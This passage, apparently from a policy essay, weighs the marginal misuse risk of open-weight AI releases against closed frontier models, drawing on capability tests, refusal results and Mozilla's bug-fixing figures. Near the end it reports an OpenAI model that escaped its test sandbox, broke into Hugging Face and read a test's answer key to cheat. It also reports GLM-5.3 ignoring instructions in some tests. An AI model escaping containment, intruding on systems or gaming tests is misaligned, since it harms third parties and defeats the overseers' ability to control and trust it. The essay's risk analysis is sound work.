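Defenders of open release reply that a model behind the frontier may add very little to the harm people can already do without it. This added harm is the model's marginal risk, which is minimal if the model only offers abilities that are already cheap and easy to get, according to the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

OpenAI used this reasoning before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace and colleagues (2026) trained gpt-oss, as an attacker might, to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. It still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that was below the company's "High" risk level in both areas. It might have slightly increased what people could do in biology beyond what other open-weight models already allowed. They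 concluded that the release would cause limited new harm.

That careful test supports the reply, but a small increase in danger can add to a danger that is already large. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that gpt-oss-120b scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's frontier closed model on questions about the practical know-how of handling pathogens. Models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, and the best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. So gpt-oss added little partly because other developers had already released models that were nearly as good.

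Small steps of this kind also compound. If ten successive releases each improve on the best open-weight model by 5%, the best open-weight model becomes 63% more capable.

The reply also depends on what "already available" means. A stronger model behind filters and account checks is easier for a bank to get than for a criminal. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 refused none of the hacking or sensitive biology tasks in a test by SaferAI, a safety non-profit. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the cyber test on it. GLM-5.2 therefore adds a great deal for someone who can't get past Opus 4.7's refusals.

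The better baseline is therefore the best model attackers can already use without effective safeguards. By that standard, most latecomers add little misuse risk at any given time, because someone else has already published a stronger model. The risk comes mainly from releases that raise the baseline.

GLM-5.3 did raise it. The security firm Irregular tested the model in 13 simulated multi-stage attacks, and it completed 3 at least once. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that this was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, though it still trailed the leading models. By Z.ai's own figures, however, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws.

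A comparison on release day can also miss later harm, because users can retrain the model. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* makes this point about DeepSeek-R1.

### How much do defenders gain?

If a latecomer is six months behind, defenders with access to the leaders' models have six months to fix their software before attackers can download something similar. Defenders can fix many bugs in that time. Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in its Firefox browser in 2025 and 423 in April 2026. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic's restricted model found 271 of the bugs, and Mozilla rated 180 of those high severity. Some of the flaws AI found were 15 or 20 years old.

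Mozilla needed more than 100 people to write and review the code for this effort. Many organisations have neither the staff nor early access to a leading developer's model, so the delay protects them much less.

The delay also seems to be getting shorter. AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months on cyber skills for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, but 4 to 7 months for DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. An organisation that needs five months to repair its systems had enough time under the old gap but might not under the new one. A latecomer that spends new money on catching up therefore leaves defenders less time, even if it handles each model as carefully as before.

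Fixing a bug can help attackers. Firefox's code is public, so anyone can see a fix before users receive the update. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 could turn such fixes into working exploits that needed only one click from the victim. It did this for six Firefox releases, at about $1,000 each.

Z.ai also tried to give defenders a head start. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, and gave selected security partners early access. At its April pace, Mozilla would fix about 200 bugs in two weeks, which is useful but far fewer than it could fix in five months. Z.ai says its models have also found more than 2,400 security flaws, including some in the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs much of the internet.

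Open weights have helped defenders in an emergency too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate the break-in by OpenAI's experimental model. The Stack reports that the company saw a further benefit in keeping the attacker's data on its own hardware.

But attackers also benefit from private copies that never refuse requests. The case for waiting is even weaker for biological weapons, because a few months' notice of a dangerous model isn't enough time to develop and distribute many vaccines.

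### Could a rich leader be more dangerous?

A careful company with a very powerful model can pose more risk than a careless company with a weaker one. Suppose that, without safeguards, a leader's model could do k times as much damage as a latecomer's if the same people tried to misuse both. If the latecomer adds no safeguards, the leader's model is safer only if its own safeguards prevent more than 1 − 1/k of the damage it could do. That threshold is 50% when k is 2, 90% when k is 10, and 99% when k is 100.

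The evidence is mixed on whether leaders meet that standard. Opus 4.7's refusals in SaferAI's test would probably be enough for a fairly large k, at least against someone using ordinary prompts. The safeguards that the hacker in Addis Ababa faced wouldn't be enough even for a k of 2. A leader can at least add checks and ban accounts when it learns of such cases.

However, filters on users' requests can't stop an attack that no user requested. An OpenAI model was taking a cybersecurity test when it escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it, and broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026) describes this as the first publicly documented AI attack carried out without human direction. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* reports that the model used its access to read the test's answer key, so it seems to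 have broken in to cheat. The work took hours instead of the weeks a skilled human would have needed.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported access to a limited set of internal data and several credentials, but no sign of tampering with its public models. So the harm was small and traceable this time, but it came from one of the richest developers, through a model the public couldn't use, and stricter rules for latecomers wouldn't have prevented it.

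More money can reduce or increase this kind of harm, because it pays for better containment but also for more capable models that are harder to contain. Latecomers face the same problem some months later. GLM-5.3 repeatedly ignored instructions in some of Irregular's other tests, although it is less capable than the leaders' best models. A latecomer that builds a model as capable as OpenAI's experimental one will need a stronger sandbox than the one that failed at OpenAI.
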